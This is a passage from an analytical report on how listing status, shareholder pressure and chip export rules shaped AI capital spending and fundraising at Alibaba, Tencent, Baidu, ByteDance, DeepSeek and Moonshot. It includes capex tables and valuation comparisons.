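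This did not mean an immediate cut. According to 钛媒体's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*, Wu said Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese computing power and its suppliers. Investment would be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and the group's cash flow would turn positive in the second half of 2028. Alibaba also kept its 2030 cloud goals of US$100 billion in external revenue and a 20% margin.

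The revenue goal is less demanding than it sounds. The cloud and chip business already brought in about US$36 billion a year, including sales to other parts of Alibaba. Growth of 30% in 2027 and 50% in each of the next three years would raise that to about US$160 billion. Even if only two-thirds came from outside customers, Alibaba would pass its goal. Wu therefore risked little by keeping the goal, and doing so gave investors a reason to treat the setback as temporary.

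### A concession to shareholders or a shortage of chips

Shareholders had reason to want a concession. Alibaba's shares had fallen about 43% between the start of the year and the results. The August share sale had diluted shareholders' holdings, while Alibaba spent only US$221 million on buybacks from July to September, about 3% of its capex.

But the timing suggests that the export rule was the main reason. Alibaba had set the 20-gigawatt target only 58 days earlier, after a quarter with the largest cash outflow since the pledge. Managers probably wouldn't have announced such an expensive goal in September if complaints about cash had been decisive. Access to foreign chips, however, changed in the week of the call. Ganglani reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also said that week that training the company's next model would take longer and that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

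The order of the changes supports the same explanation. Wu questioned a goal for 2032 while predicting that the heaviest spending was still to come, whereas managers trying to please impatient shareholders would normally cut the next few quarters' spending, because that affects cash flow soonest. Wu also said customers wanted more computing power than Alibaba could supply, which would be a reason to build more unless chips were the constraint.

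The forecast of positive cash flow is the part that looks most like a response to investors, since nothing in the export rule required a date. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Alibaba Q2 2027* (2026), management also promised disciplined spending and a return to positive free cash flow. Shareholders now know how long Alibaba expects them to wait, and they can hold managers to that date if cash is still flowing out in 2029.

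Alibaba can probably afford the wait unless its spending rises too far. It had 488 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September, before subtracting its debts. By mid-2028, it would use up about 241 billion of that if free cash flow stayed at −34.5 billion a quarter, and almost all of it if the quarterly outflow doubled. Wu's prediction of a spending peak makes a larger outflow quite possible, so Alibaba may want to sell shares again before its cash flow turns positive.

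Alibaba could also raise money through its chip subsidiary, T-Head, which has filed confidentially for a listing, 凤凰网 reported. T-Head could sell shares to help pay for more production. Its chips would also make Alibaba's capex harder to interpret. Wu expects them to be more profitable than the chips Alibaba buys, so capex could fall while computing power kept growing. In that case, a budget cut would not indicate a concession to investors or a shortage.

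The share-price reaction is mixed. AktienCheck's *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026) reports that the Hong Kong shares fell about 5% on news of the export rule. Investors who thought Alibaba was wasting money on data centres should have partly welcomed a rule that limited its building. The fall suggests investors cared more about losing chips than saving cash, although the rule would also have hurt a company with no plans to expand.

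After the results, Alibaba's shares rose at first in New York but closed down 1.3%, on a day when the Nasdaq 100 lost more than 2%. The next morning in Hong Kong they were up 2.4% while the Hang Seng Tech Index was down 3.9%, an abnormal return of about 6 percentage points if Alibaba normally moves in line with the index. Investors may have welcomed the prospect of lower capex and a date for positive cash flow, or they may equally have welcomed the fast growth in cloud revenue. The bank Mizuho raised its target price from US$200 to US$205 and called the export rule a delay that did not change the case for buying the shares.

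The evidence supports only the conclusion that a supply limit forced Alibaba to change its long-term plans and that Wu presented the change in a way that would reassure shareholders. If Washington relaxed the rule, or T-Head produced chips faster than expected, and Alibaba still built less than it had planned in September, shareholder pressure would become a much better explanation.

### Whether the pledge protected spending

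A public multi-year budget can protect investment from quarterly pressure. Once Alibaba has promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, investors can attribute a weak quarter to spending they already expected. Cutting the budget would embarrass managers and might look like an admission that demand for AI was disappointing. In Stein's terms, the public promise makes it harder for managers to sacrifice future profits for better results today.

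Alibaba's conduct is consistent with this. It increased capex by 75% in a quarter when adjusted profit fell by more than a third, and by 60% year on year in the next quarter, when adjusted profit missed forecasts. But the Alibaba Partnership's control over board nominations also makes managers hard to remove, and the company had hundreds of billions of yuan in the bank, so it might have spent just as much without the pledge.

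The pattern of Alibaba's spending also suggests that the pledge had little effect on how much it spent. After one year, the company had spent about 5 billion yuan less than an even pace required. Over the next two quarters, it spent 55 billion yuan more than that pace required. Customer demand and chip deliveries explain this jump better than a wish to keep the pledge.

The pledge did not lift Alibaba's share price on the first day. Alibaba may have been addressing the government and its cloud customers, which it would have reason to do even without public shareholders. It published the figure a week after its co-founder Jack Ma was seen at a meeting where Xi Jinping praised private business, and a large investment in Chinese technology was a good way to respond. Cloud customers choosing a supplier also want to know that it will have enough computing power in two years' time.

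Alibaba's spending so far fits poorly with catering theory, which predicts that the company would spend most when investors were enthusiastic. Capex was lowest in the two quarters after September 2025, when the shares had jumped on a promise to spend more, and highest in 2026, when the shares were losing value. Delivery times seriously weaken this comparison. Chips can take months to arrive, so Alibaba may have ordered some of the hardware it paid for in the spring of 2026 while investors were still enthusiastic. Capex in 2027 will be a fairer test, because Alibaba will decide much of it after the fall in its shares.

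The pledge no longer commits Alibaba to much of that spending. To meet it, Alibaba needs to spend only another 140 billion yuan by March 2028, or about 23 billion a quarter. It could cut capex by more than half from its latest level and still meet the target. Only the 20-gigawatt goal would commit it to building on the scale Wu described for 2027 and 2028, and Alibaba may now lower that goal.

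## How Tencent, Baidu and the unlisted ByteDance decide what to spend

Tencent's capital spending rose from 13.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025 to 81.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company was listed throughout, so listing alone cannot explain the increase. Being listed may still affect how Tencent responds when chip supply, prices or competition change.

### Tencent's capex

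Amounts are in billions of yuan.

| Quarter | Capex | Share of revenue | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 27.5 | 15% | about +47 |
| April–June 2025 | 19.1 | 10% | +43.0 |
| July–September 2025 | 13.0 | 7% | +58.5 |
| October–December 2025 | 19.6 | 10% | about +34 |
| January–March 2026 | 31.9 | 16% | – |
| April–June 2026 | 52.8 | 26% | −13.8 |
| July–September 2026 | 81.4 | 39% | −69.1 |

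Tencent's capex in the first nine months of 2026 was more than twice its total for 2025. Its free cash flow in the second quarter was negative for the first time since 2005, according to Longport. The 2026 capex figures come from Tencent's third-quarter filing, and most of the 2025 figures come from Tencent's *AI Strengthened Existing Core Businesses* (2026) and Tencent (2025). The first-quarter figures were calculated by subtracting the other quarters from totals for longer periods.

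Tencent and Alibaba together spent 131.9 billion yuan in July to September 2026, according to 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026). The sum agrees with the companies' own figures, but Tencent's 81.4 billion counts equipment when the company takes it on rather than when it pays for it. Its capex payments that quarter were 65.1 billion. The Beijing News (新京报) reported that Tencent's managers asked investors to use the payments figure to avoid counting the same spending twice.

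Neither figure includes the advance payments Tencent made to suppliers for computing power, which it records under operating cash flow. Without them, free cash flow would have been 16.9 billion yuan instead of −69.1 billion, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026). The advance payments therefore came to about 86 billion yuan, more than the 65.1 billion Tencent paid in capex.

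### Why Tencent spent little in 2025 and so much in 2026

In March 2025 Tencent said it would sharply raise AI spending, Fortune (2025) reported, and it told investors to expect capex in the low teens as a percentage of revenue. The actual figure for the year was 10.5%. Tencent lowered its guidance in November 2025 and said this was because of the availability of AI chips, not a change in strategy, according to Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q3 2025 earnings summary*. Reuters' *Tencent pledges higher AI investment in 2026* (2026) reports that the company gave the same explanation in March 2026, acknowledging that American export limits had held back its plans.

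The explanation is credible because Tencent had plenty of money. Its operations generated 85.3 billion yuan in the quarter when capex was lowest, according to Jiemian's *Tencent's profit jumps nearly 20% in Q3*, and it held 102.4 billion yuan more in cash than it owed. But Alibaba faced the same export limits and spent more than twice as much that quarter.

The difference may be partly due to which chips each company wanted. Tencent's managers said in March 2026 that they wanted the most advanced chips for training, preferred buying to renting, and did not see designing their own chips as a top priority, according to Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Trans): Sees clear opportunity to ramp up AI investment* (2026). Alibaba could use chips from its subsidiary T-Head, so a shortage of foreign chips would hold Tencent back more. Tencent's managers may also have found the shortage convenient, since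 low capex kept cash flow strong, but they spent heavily once they could get more chips.

Tencent gave no capex target for 2026, but its managers said in March that computing capacity would grow faster in the second half of the year as the company rented more, bought high-end imported chips that had become available again, and added more Chinese ones. Capex then roughly followed that timetable. By August, Tencent needed the capacity to improve its Hunyuan models, run its work agent WorkBuddy and coding tool CodeBuddy, and serve cloud customers, according to AlphaSense's *Tencent Holdings Ltd Earnings*. Higher equipment prices also account for some of the increase in capex.

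At an internal meeting on 16 November, Tencent's managers told staff that a company that did not invest in AI would be overtaken, and called this a matter of survival, according to 定焦One's *腾讯不佛了* (2026). This suggests they were more afraid of competitors than of shareholders. However, the remarks reached the press around the time of the results, so the managers may have expected investors to read them too.

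### Buying back shares or buying chips

In a buyback, a company spends cash on its own shares and usually cancels them, so each remaining share represents a larger portion of the profits. Tencent bought back 153.4 million shares in 2025, about 1.7% of the company, for HK$80 billion. It bought more in 2024, when its goal was HK$100 billion, according to The Standard's *Tencent's net soars 72pc amid video games boom*.

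The return on a buyback is roughly the company's yearly profit per share divided by the price it pays for each share. Tencent's adjusted profit in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about HK$34 a share over a year, and it paid an average of HK$441 for the shares it bought, a return of about 8% if profits stay the same. A shareholder should prefer that Tencent buy chips only if they earn more than that, plus something extra for the risk. At HK$350 a share, the return on a buyback rises to almost 10%, so chips have to earn more to justify buying them when the share price is low.

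Tencent paid an average of about HK$520 a share to buy back its stock in 2025. It bought far fewer shares in 2026, even though they were cheaper. In March 2026 it said it would reduce buybacks to help pay for new AI products, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent to double AI spending after 13% growth* (2026). It spent HK$16.9 billion on buybacks in the second quarter, Tencent (2026) reported, and about HK$7 billion in the third, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：三季度回购1586.76万股，耗资约70亿港元* (2026).

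Tencent's spending priorities reversed over a year. According to Dolphin Research, it spent 19.2 billion yuan buying back its own shares in the third quarter of 2025, one and a half times its capex. A year later, its capex was more than 13 times its buybacks.

But the cut in buybacks saved only about 13 billion yuan compared with the same quarter of 2025, while capex rose by 68 billion. Tencent paid for most of the increase with its cash and new borrowing. Its borrowings rose from 251 billion yuan at the start of the year to 380 billion, and it went from 146.9 billion of net cash at the end of March to 13.7 billion of net debt six months later, Huxiu reported. It also owned roughly 900 billion yuan of stakes in other companies, so the debt posed little danger.

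Tencent protected its dividend rather than its buybacks. In March it proposed raising the annual dividend by 18%, and it paid out 41.6 billion yuan in the second quarter, according to Game Industry Library. Companies usually avoid cutting dividends because investors treat a cut as a sign of trouble, but they can reduce buybacks more quietly.

The share price of Prosus, Tencent's largest shareholder, is a rough measure of how investors felt about the trade-off between AI spending and buybacks. Prosus shares rose more than 1% in March 2025, when Tencent announced higher AI spending together with at least HK$80 billion of buybacks and a larger dividend. They fell 4% a year later, when Tencent announced higher AI spending and smaller buybacks. Bloomberg reported that the lack of concrete investment targets also disappointed investors, so the buybacks were not the only difference.

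### The reaction to Tencent's November results

Tencent published its third-quarter results after trading closed on 18 November 2026. By late the next morning, its shares had fallen 5.95% to HK$350.60, close to their lowest since August 2024, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯控股绩后低开低走跌近6% 三季报资本开支激增527%* (2026). They had already dropped 3.7% to HK$376 on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Tencent Closes at HK$376 Ahead of Board Review of Third-Quarter Results* (2026). The US had tightened its chip rules on 16 November.

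Investors had several reasons to sell besides the capex figure. Revenue of 207.3 billion yuan missed forecasts of about 210.2 billion, adjusted operating profit fell 6%, and Tencent warned that its next model might take longer. Alibaba's shares also fell sharply on 19 November, before it reported its own results, so some of Tencent's fall must have come from worries about the whole sector, although Tencent's results may have caused some of those worries.

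The brokers' forecasts suggest investors were becoming warier about the future. The Chinese investment bank CICC lowered its profit forecasts for 2026 and 2027 by only 2% and 7%, but cut its target price for the shares by 29%. Morgan Stanley cut its target by almost 13%, to HK$480, and named higher AI investment as a reason.

Tencent did not respond by cutting spending. Its managers said on the November call that capex payments would stay near their peak through 2027 and then probably fall, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). President Martin Lau predicted much better financial results from 2028, when he expected equipment to be cheaper and Tencent to have finished much of its building. A day later, Alibaba's managers predicted that their company would return to positive cash flow the same year. Both companies may have been trying to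 reassure investors, but they also depend on Chinese chipmakers that will need time to expand.

Tencent's managers have tried to change what investors look at. In March, the company asked them to treat AI spending as an early investment rather than an ordinary running cost, according to KrASIA's *Tencent beats Q4 expectations, but rising AI costs weigh on outlook*. It now also reports operating profit without its new AI products. On that measure, profit rose 8% to 83.3 billion yuan in the third quarter, so the new products lost about 15.2 billion. As at Alibaba, showing the AI losses separately gives managers less reason to cut AI spending to protect reported profit.

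Investor pressure may have had more effect on how Tencent used its chips. In August, managers said Tencent could make a profit of more than 30% by reselling computing power it had paid for in advance, but would not do so. By November, Tencent was renting out more of its capacity, and its cloud revenue growth had risen to 35%, from 21% in the previous quarter. Huxiu's commentator attributes the change partly to investors' anxiety about returns and partly to more efficient models, which freed some chips. The second reason would also apply to an unlisted company.

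A fall in Tencent's spending in 2027 would be hard to interpret. The company is withdrawing from some prepaid computing contracts because of the American rule and may get money back, so its cash flow could improve even if managers had conceded nothing to shareholders.

### Baidu's smaller budget and its chip unit

Baidu can afford to spend less because AI is weakening the advertising business that funds its spending. Its advertising revenue fell 15% year on year in the second quarter of 2025 and 18% in the third, to 15.3 billion yuan, as Baidu replaced ordinary search results with AI answers that carried fewer advertisements. Its capex in the first half of that year was about 7 billion yuan, less than Tencent spent in its lowest quarter. Baidu's managers said in November 2025 that they had invested more than 100 billion yuan in AI since March 2023, but that total covers much more than data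 centres.

In the same quarter, Baidu wrote off 16.2 billion yuan of older infrastructure that no longer met its needs. The write-off caused a large net loss but used no cash. A company's capex doesn't show what the equipment it buys will be worth a few years later.

On 1 January 2026, Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing. Kunlunxin would raise money by selling its own shares and remain a Baidu subsidiary. If new shares made up a tenth of the enlarged company, Baidu's stake would fall from about 59% to 53%, but Baidu would not have to issue any shares. Baidu's shareholders would also get a market price for a business whose value they otherwise have to guess.

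Kunlunxin's public valuation probably matters more to Baidu than the money a listing would raise. Baidu had almost 300 billion yuan in cash and investments in September 2025, before subtracting its debts, while investors valued all of Kunlunxin at about 21 billion yuan in its latest private funding round. Baidu's shares rose about 9% in Hong Kong on the first trading day after the filing, although other technology shares rose too. The case is better evidence that being listed affects how a group arranges its businesses than that it affects how many chips the group buys. A private owner could also sell part of a chip unit to raise money, but would gain less from giving the unit a public price.

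Baidu also announced a buyback programme of up to US$5 billion and its first dividend policy in February 2026, a month before Tencent said it would buy back less. Robin Li controls most of Baidu's votes, so other shareholders could not have forced him to do this. He may have wanted a higher share price anyway, or Baidu may have had fewer good uses for the cash.

### ByteDance's spending without public shareholders

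ByteDance publishes no accounts, so its capex figures come from journalists' unnamed sources. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company planned to spend about US$12 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Another report the same week put its total capex plan at more than 150 billion yuan, or about US$20 billion, with roughly half to be spent abroad. Both figures could be right, because the first covers only AI. ByteDance called the reports inaccurate but gave no figures of its own.

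In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had a preliminary plan for 160 billion yuan of capex in 2026, including about 85 billion for AI processors, after roughly 150 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure agrees with the earlier one but supports it only mildly, since the later sources may have been repeating the same budget. The 2026 plan predates the jump in Tencent's and Alibaba's spending, and ByteDance may have changed it since.

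Plans are also poor evidence of spending, even when a company announces them publicly. Tencent missed its public guidance in 2025, but it later published its actual spending in audited accounts. Outsiders have no such way to correct ByteDance's figures. People who leak a budget may have something to gain, for example by persuading chip suppliers that ByteDance will be a large customer.

ByteDance can pay for these plans mainly from its advertising and shopping businesses. Press reports put its 2025 profit at around US$50 billion, more than twice the reported capex. It has also borrowed from banks. It therefore does not need to sell shares to buy chips, and in this respect it is much more like Tencent than like Zhipu or MiniMax.

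ByteDance is unlisted but can still face demands from shareholders. Its investors include Susquehanna and General Atlantic, and its staff own shares that they cannot sell on an exchange. It regularly buys shares back from employees, and its 2025 offer valued the company at more than US$330 billion, so it must also divide its cash between buybacks and chips. But it chooses the timing and price of each offer, and its managers have no daily share price from which to judge how investors reacted to the latest budget.

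### The four groups compared

The table compares capex with revenue. Amounts are in billions of yuan.

| Group | Capex in 2025 | Share of revenue | Latest figure for 2026 | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (listed) | 79.2 | 10.5% | 81.4 (July–September) | 39% |
| Alibaba (listed) | about 120 | about 12% | 50.5 (July–September) | 19% |
| Baidu (listed) | about 7 (January–June) | about 10% | – | – |
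| ByteDance (private) | about 150, from unnamed sources | about 11% | 160 (preliminary full-year plan) | about 12% of 2025 revenue |

Baidu's capex is operating cash flow minus free cash flow. ByteDance's percentages use its reported revenue target for 2025, about US$186 billion.

All four groups apparently spent between 10% and 12% of their revenue in 2025. ByteDance, which is unlisted, was in the middle, so there is no sign that public shareholders made the listed groups spend unusually little or much. Even if ByteDance's true spending was a quarter higher or lower, its share would be between about 8% and 14%, still close to the others.

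Revenue is an imperfect basis for comparing capex, because an online shop keeps less of each yuan it takes in than a games company does. In July to September 2026, Tencent spent more than Alibaba relative to revenue but less relative to operating cash flow. Tencent's capex payments were about 73% of its operating cash flow before prepayments for computing power, while Alibaba's capex was about three times its operating cash flow. Alibaba's greater financial strain helps to explain why it sold new shares in August while Tencent borrowed.

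Tencent's and Alibaba's capex moved differently during 2025, but both rose steeply in the spring of 2026. Shareholders have much more voting power at Tencent than at Alibaba, so the shared rise suggests a common cause, such as chip supply or demand for AI agents. Shareholder pressure could still have played a part, because the same large funds often own shares in both companies and may want the same things from each.

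Four groups are too few to separate these causes. Only ByteDance is private, so any difference between it and the other three could come from its video apps, its foreign data centres or its founder as easily as from its ownership. ByteDance may also have stayed private because it earns enough to do without public investors. In that case, its profits would explain both its ownership and its ability to spend.

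Reliable figures for ByteDance's 2026 spending would be more useful than another quarter of Tencent's results. If ByteDance's capex also rose to several times its 2025 level, shareholder pressure would not be needed to explain the surge at the listed groups. If it stayed near 12% of revenue while Tencent's reached 39%, listing would become a more plausible cause, but researchers would first have to check whether ByteDance could get the chips and whether it had rented computing power instead.

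## DeepSeek and Moonshot: what private ownership changes

Unlike ByteDance, DeepSeek had no profitable apps to pay for its chips when Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023. Until June 2026, all its funding came from Liang's hedge fund, High-Flyer, according to the research firm Sacra.

### Living off a hedge fund

Liang once ran DeepSeek on the principle of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization", according to a commentary translated by Sinocism (2026). DeepSeek therefore had no outside investors to persuade, published no accounts and made no revenue promises. It sold access to its models but earned very little from it, with 2025 revenue of roughly 48 million yuan (US$7 million), according to 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*. The same article puts revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at about ten times that amount. Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was 15 times DeepSeek's, even though DeepSeek's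 R1 was far more famous than any Zhipu model.

About a month after R1's success, DeepSeek published three sets of code that helped explain how it had built its models so cheaply, according to The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). DeepSeek went on refusing outside money for another year, so a wish to attract investors is a poor explanation for its openness in this period.

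DeepSeek still had some exposure to financial markets because it relied on the hedge fund High-Flyer. Hedge funds earn money from fees and trading profits, so a bad run of trades could have shrunk the lab's budget, though outsiders cannot tell whether that ever happened.

### Two funding rounds in six months

Li (2026) reports in *DeepSeek eyes US$70 billion valuation and Shanghai IPO* that DeepSeek changed course because of surging computing costs. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* reports that Liang told investors computing power was the lab's biggest constraint.

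DeepSeek's first funding round began in April 2026. Tencent and Alibaba entered talks within days, according to Dina's *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation* (2026). In May, TMTPOST expected both companies and a state chip fund to lead a 70-billion-yuan round (*DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits*, 2026). DeepSeek eventually raised about 51 billion yuan, and neither Alibaba nor the chip fund was among the investors listed in 金融界's *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调，尚未签订正式的上市辅导协议* (2026).

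Liang invested the most, about 20 billion yuan. Tencent put in about 10 billion and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com and the investment firms Monolith and IDG each contributed about 3 billion, and two smaller firms contributed 1.5 billion each. The National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund added 980 million. A source quoted in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) said Liang led the round to keep control of DeepSeek's direction.

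DeepSeek started a second funding round within weeks, then suspended it in late July. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that Liang was frustrated that remarks to investors had spread online. The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 reported that the talks had resumed by 5 August with a target of 50 billion yuan, but that some investors who had taken part earlier had not heard about it. By November, 钛媒体's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？* put the total raised in the round at 105.5 billion yuan, led by Tencent and CATL.

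Reported valuations differ, partly because some include the new money and others do not.

| Stage in 2026 | Amount | Valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, first talks | – | About US$10 billion | Dina |
| May, planned first round | 70 billion yuan | US$45 billion before new money | TMTPOST |
| June, first round closes | About 50 billion yuan | About 400 billion yuan after new money | Jiang |
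| June, first round closes | About 50 billion yuan | About 351 billion yuan after new money | Sacra |
| June, first round closes | Over 50 billion yuan | About 367.5 billion yuan before new money | Sinocism |
| July, second round sought | At least 10 billion yuan | At least 480 billion yuan before new money | Fan and Li |
| October, second round | 100 billion yuan | About 500 billion yuan before new money | 孔 |
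| October, second round | US$15.9 billion | US$90 billion | Sacra, quoting Crunchbase |

The gap between 351 billion and 400 billion is close to the size of the first round, so some reports may have confused the value before the investment with the value after it.

Company records support the October figures. 鉅亨網 reported that DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 21.1% in the second round. If new investors paid for that increase at a pre-round valuation of 500 billion yuan, they put in 105.5 billion yuan, the same total 钛媒体 had given two weeks earlier. DeepSeek would then be worth about 605 billion yuan (roughly US$90 billion) after the round.

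DeepSeek doubled the size of the round without raising its valuation. The new investors received 17.4% of the company at a valuation of 500 billion yuan, but would have received 13.1% for the same money at 700 billion. Liang, by far the largest owner, took most of the extra dilution. 孔 suggests that Liang cared more about who the shareholders were than about the valuation, since many of them supply chips, electricity or computing power, or could use the models. A modest valuation also makes it more likely that the investors will profit from an IPO, which would help DeepSeek if it needed them again.

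The two rounds raised about 156 billion yuan. Even without Liang's 20 billion, that is more than Alibaba, Zhipu and MiniMax together raised in their July and August sales. A lab can evidently raise enormous sums without a listing, at least if it is as famous as DeepSeek. But the prospect of a listing probably helped, because investors pay more for a stake they expect to be able to sell.

### Preparing for Shanghai

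In September, DeepSeek was in the early stages of preparing for a Shanghai listing. The bank CITIC Securities had begun examining the company but had not signed the formal agreement that precedes a mainland IPO, 金融界 reported. A former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse joined DeepSeek as chief financial officer that month, according to 孔. The company aimed to finish its financial report by the end of December, according to 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026). Trading could begin early in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

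字母榜 links the hurry to the Shanghai exchange's Guideline No. 10 and calls its criteria almost tailor-made for DeepSeek. The timing fits, but DeepSeek, like Zhipu, may not need this route. By July, DeepSeek's revenue had passed the 300 million yuan that another standard requires.

A shortage of cash does not explain the hurry either. At the rate DeepSeek spent on infrastructure from January to July, 156 billion yuan would last about eight years. The company must therefore be planning to spend far more, or want a listing for other reasons, such as giving its staff shares they can sell. Liang reportedly told investors in May that keeping the team stable mattered more than money and was the company's biggest challenge (Liu, 2026, *DeepSeek Financing Story*).

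### What the investors bought

The national AI fund was the only outside investor in the first round that could buy DeepSeek shares directly instead of going through Liang's partnership, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, citing The Information.

| | Most outside investors in DeepSeek's first round | National AI fund | Holder of Zhipu's Hong Kong-traded shares |
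|---|---|---|---|
| What they own | Part of a partnership run by Liang | DeepSeek shares | Zhipu shares |
| Votes | None | Yes | One per share |
| When they can sell | After five years | No five-year lock-up | Any trading day, once any lock-up ends |
| Public accounts | None before an IPO filing | None before an IPO filing | Twice a year |

The national fund has little voting power. It invested 980 million yuan in a company worth about 400 billion yuan, a stake of roughly 0.25%. As at ByteDance, the state's influence does not depend on the size of its stake.

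DeepSeek also put conditions on the investors. It first asked each for at least 5 billion yuan, all in Chinese currency, but later accepted 1.5 billion because few Chinese funds could invest 5 billion. Liu reports that Liang's most important condition was that investors not hire away DeepSeek's staff or encourage them to start their own companies. Tencent, which competes with DeepSeek for researchers, had to accept this condition to invest, although shareholders are normally the ones who make demands of managers.

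These terms almost remove the short-term pressure in Stein's model, because an investor who cannot sell until 2031 gains little from a good quarter in 2027. But the pressure may return later. Liu estimates that about 100 institutions and individuals, including insurers and local state-owned companies, fund the first-round investors, and they will eventually want their money back.

字母榜 argues that Liang will have to give up some control in an IPO, because regulators will ask how stakes in the partnership correspond to ordinary shares. Liang would still have a large enough majority to win an ordinary vote, even with one vote per share. Bloomberg estimated Liang's stake at about 78% after the first round. If Liang bought nothing in the second, the stake would have fallen to about 64%, and an IPO that sold a tenth of the enlarged company would reduce it to about 58%. The quarterly accounts that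 Shanghai requires would be a bigger change than this loss of control.

### What Liang promised

Liang told investors that DeepSeek would put AGI ahead of profit and would probably keep its best models open, according to The Standard. This warned investors who wanted something else. Zhipu's shareholders have less certainty about their company's priorities, because its managers can change their plans and shareholders can replace those managers.

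The promises were less absolute than some headlines implied. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates a leaked recording that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed. In the recording, Liang is asked how DeepSeek would balance research against public shareholders. He answers, "we want it all", and predicts a few hundred million US dollars of revenue from businesses in 2026. He says that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek could focus entirely on selling API access, which he thinks would be enough to support a listed company.

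Liang also rejected a comparison with Bell Labs, the American telephone monopoly's research laboratory, because DeepSeek had to earn money to survive. This suggests that he cares about revenue, but he was answering nervous investors, who would want to hear about a fallback.

The revenue forecast now looks achievable. 孔 reports that DeepSeek's ARR doubled to US$1 billion in about three months. That rate equals about US$83 million a month, more than DeepSeek earned from January through July combined.

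### What DeepSeek did differently

DeepSeek's work on products is the clearest change. It launched DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for building agents, and on 17 October announced that it would charge 5 yuan per thousand requests for web search through its API. The same day it updated its V4.1 Flash model to work better with Harness and with Tencent's coding tool and work agent. Any model developer would want to work well with popular tools, so the update was not necessarily a favour to Tencent, which was DeepSeek's largest outside investor.

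DeepSeek still sold no consumer subscriptions in October, although millions of people used its free chatbot. A lab trying to maximise revenue before an IPO would probably have tried selling them. According to the leaked recording, Liang wanted each model to be useful first to DeepSeek's own researchers, so that they could build the next one faster. Coding agents serve that aim, but customers want them too, so it is hard to tell whether DeepSeek worked on them for its researchers or for its customers.

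DeepSeek also began hiring much faster. On 25 June, as the first funding round was closing, it announced that it would at least double the size of every department, 字母榜 reported. In September it had about 300 staff and announced another 150 jobs, according to 金融界. Outside money is a likely cause, though DeepSeek also had to replace staff who left for competitors.

Some of the new jobs are unlikely to impress investors who want quick profits. DeepSeek began recruiting for robotics in mid-November, 鉅亨網 reported. In the leaked recording, Liang said AI with a physical body was the company's likely endpoint, but would come only after models could learn continuously. Hiring for such a distant goal weeks before a planned IPO filing fits the promise to put research first. It also lets investors imagine a larger future market.

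DeepSeek has kept publishing its research as openly as before since taking outside money. In September more than 130 authors, including Liang, described the system in which DeepSeek trains and tests agents. The system runs about three million isolated test environments a day, according to 鉅亨網. On 20 October DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models efficiently. 孔 calls this unexpected. It was also costly, because DeepSeek depends on API sales and other hosts can use the software to serve its open models more cheaply and compete with it.

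The DeepInfer announcement also contained good news for investors. DeepSeek said that each chip in one cluster earned US$38 an hour at off-peak prices. That is several times the US$5.10 an hour that Baseten expected to pay for an advanced Nvidia chip, although the US$38 is revenue before training costs and salaries. Two days later, the press reported the 100-billion-yuan funding round. DeepSeek had published similar work when it was refusing investors, so the round is unlikely to be the main reason for the release, but it may have affected the date or the choice of figures.

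Data-centre spending is the hardest part to judge. Liang told investors that DeepSeek planned to build its own large computing clusters but had not decided whether to design its own chips. The expansion began before the first funding round closed at the end of June. If DeepSeek spent its 11 billion yuan for January to July at a steady pace, it had spent more than 9 billion by then. Outside investors therefore did not start the spending, though DeepSeek may have spent more freely once it knew their money was coming.

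DeepSeek also invested about 175 million yuan in the IPO of the memory-chip maker CXMT and 141 million in that of the robot maker Unitree, according to 金融界. These are small sums for DeepSeek, but the lab had once wanted nothing to do with capital markets.

These changes all came within a few months, while demand for agents was also growing quickly, so it is hard to separate the effects of outside money from those of IPO preparation. The strongest evidence that either had an effect is the faster hiring and the arrival of a finance chief. DeepSeek's paid search could just as well be a response to customers.

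### Moonshot's impatient money

Moonshot has depended on venture investors, including IDG and HSG (formerly Sequoia Capital China), since Yang Zhilin founded it in 2023. In May 2026 the company raised more than US$2 billion from backers including the delivery company Meituan, the state-owned operator China Mobile and the investment firm CPE, according to China Money Network.

A venture fund usually has about ten years to return money to its own investors, and an IPO is the usual way to sell a stake this large. Until then, the fund can judge the company by the price investors pay in each new funding round.

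A private lab that raises money every few months has nearly as much reason as a listed firm to keep producing good news. Moonshot's valuation rose from US$4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to more than US$20 billion in May and US$35 billion after a round in about July, according to 晚点LatePost. By September it was seeking money at a valuation of US$50 billion. 字母榜 reported that in February Moonshot opened a round at a valuation of US$17 billion on the same day it completed one at US$8 billion.

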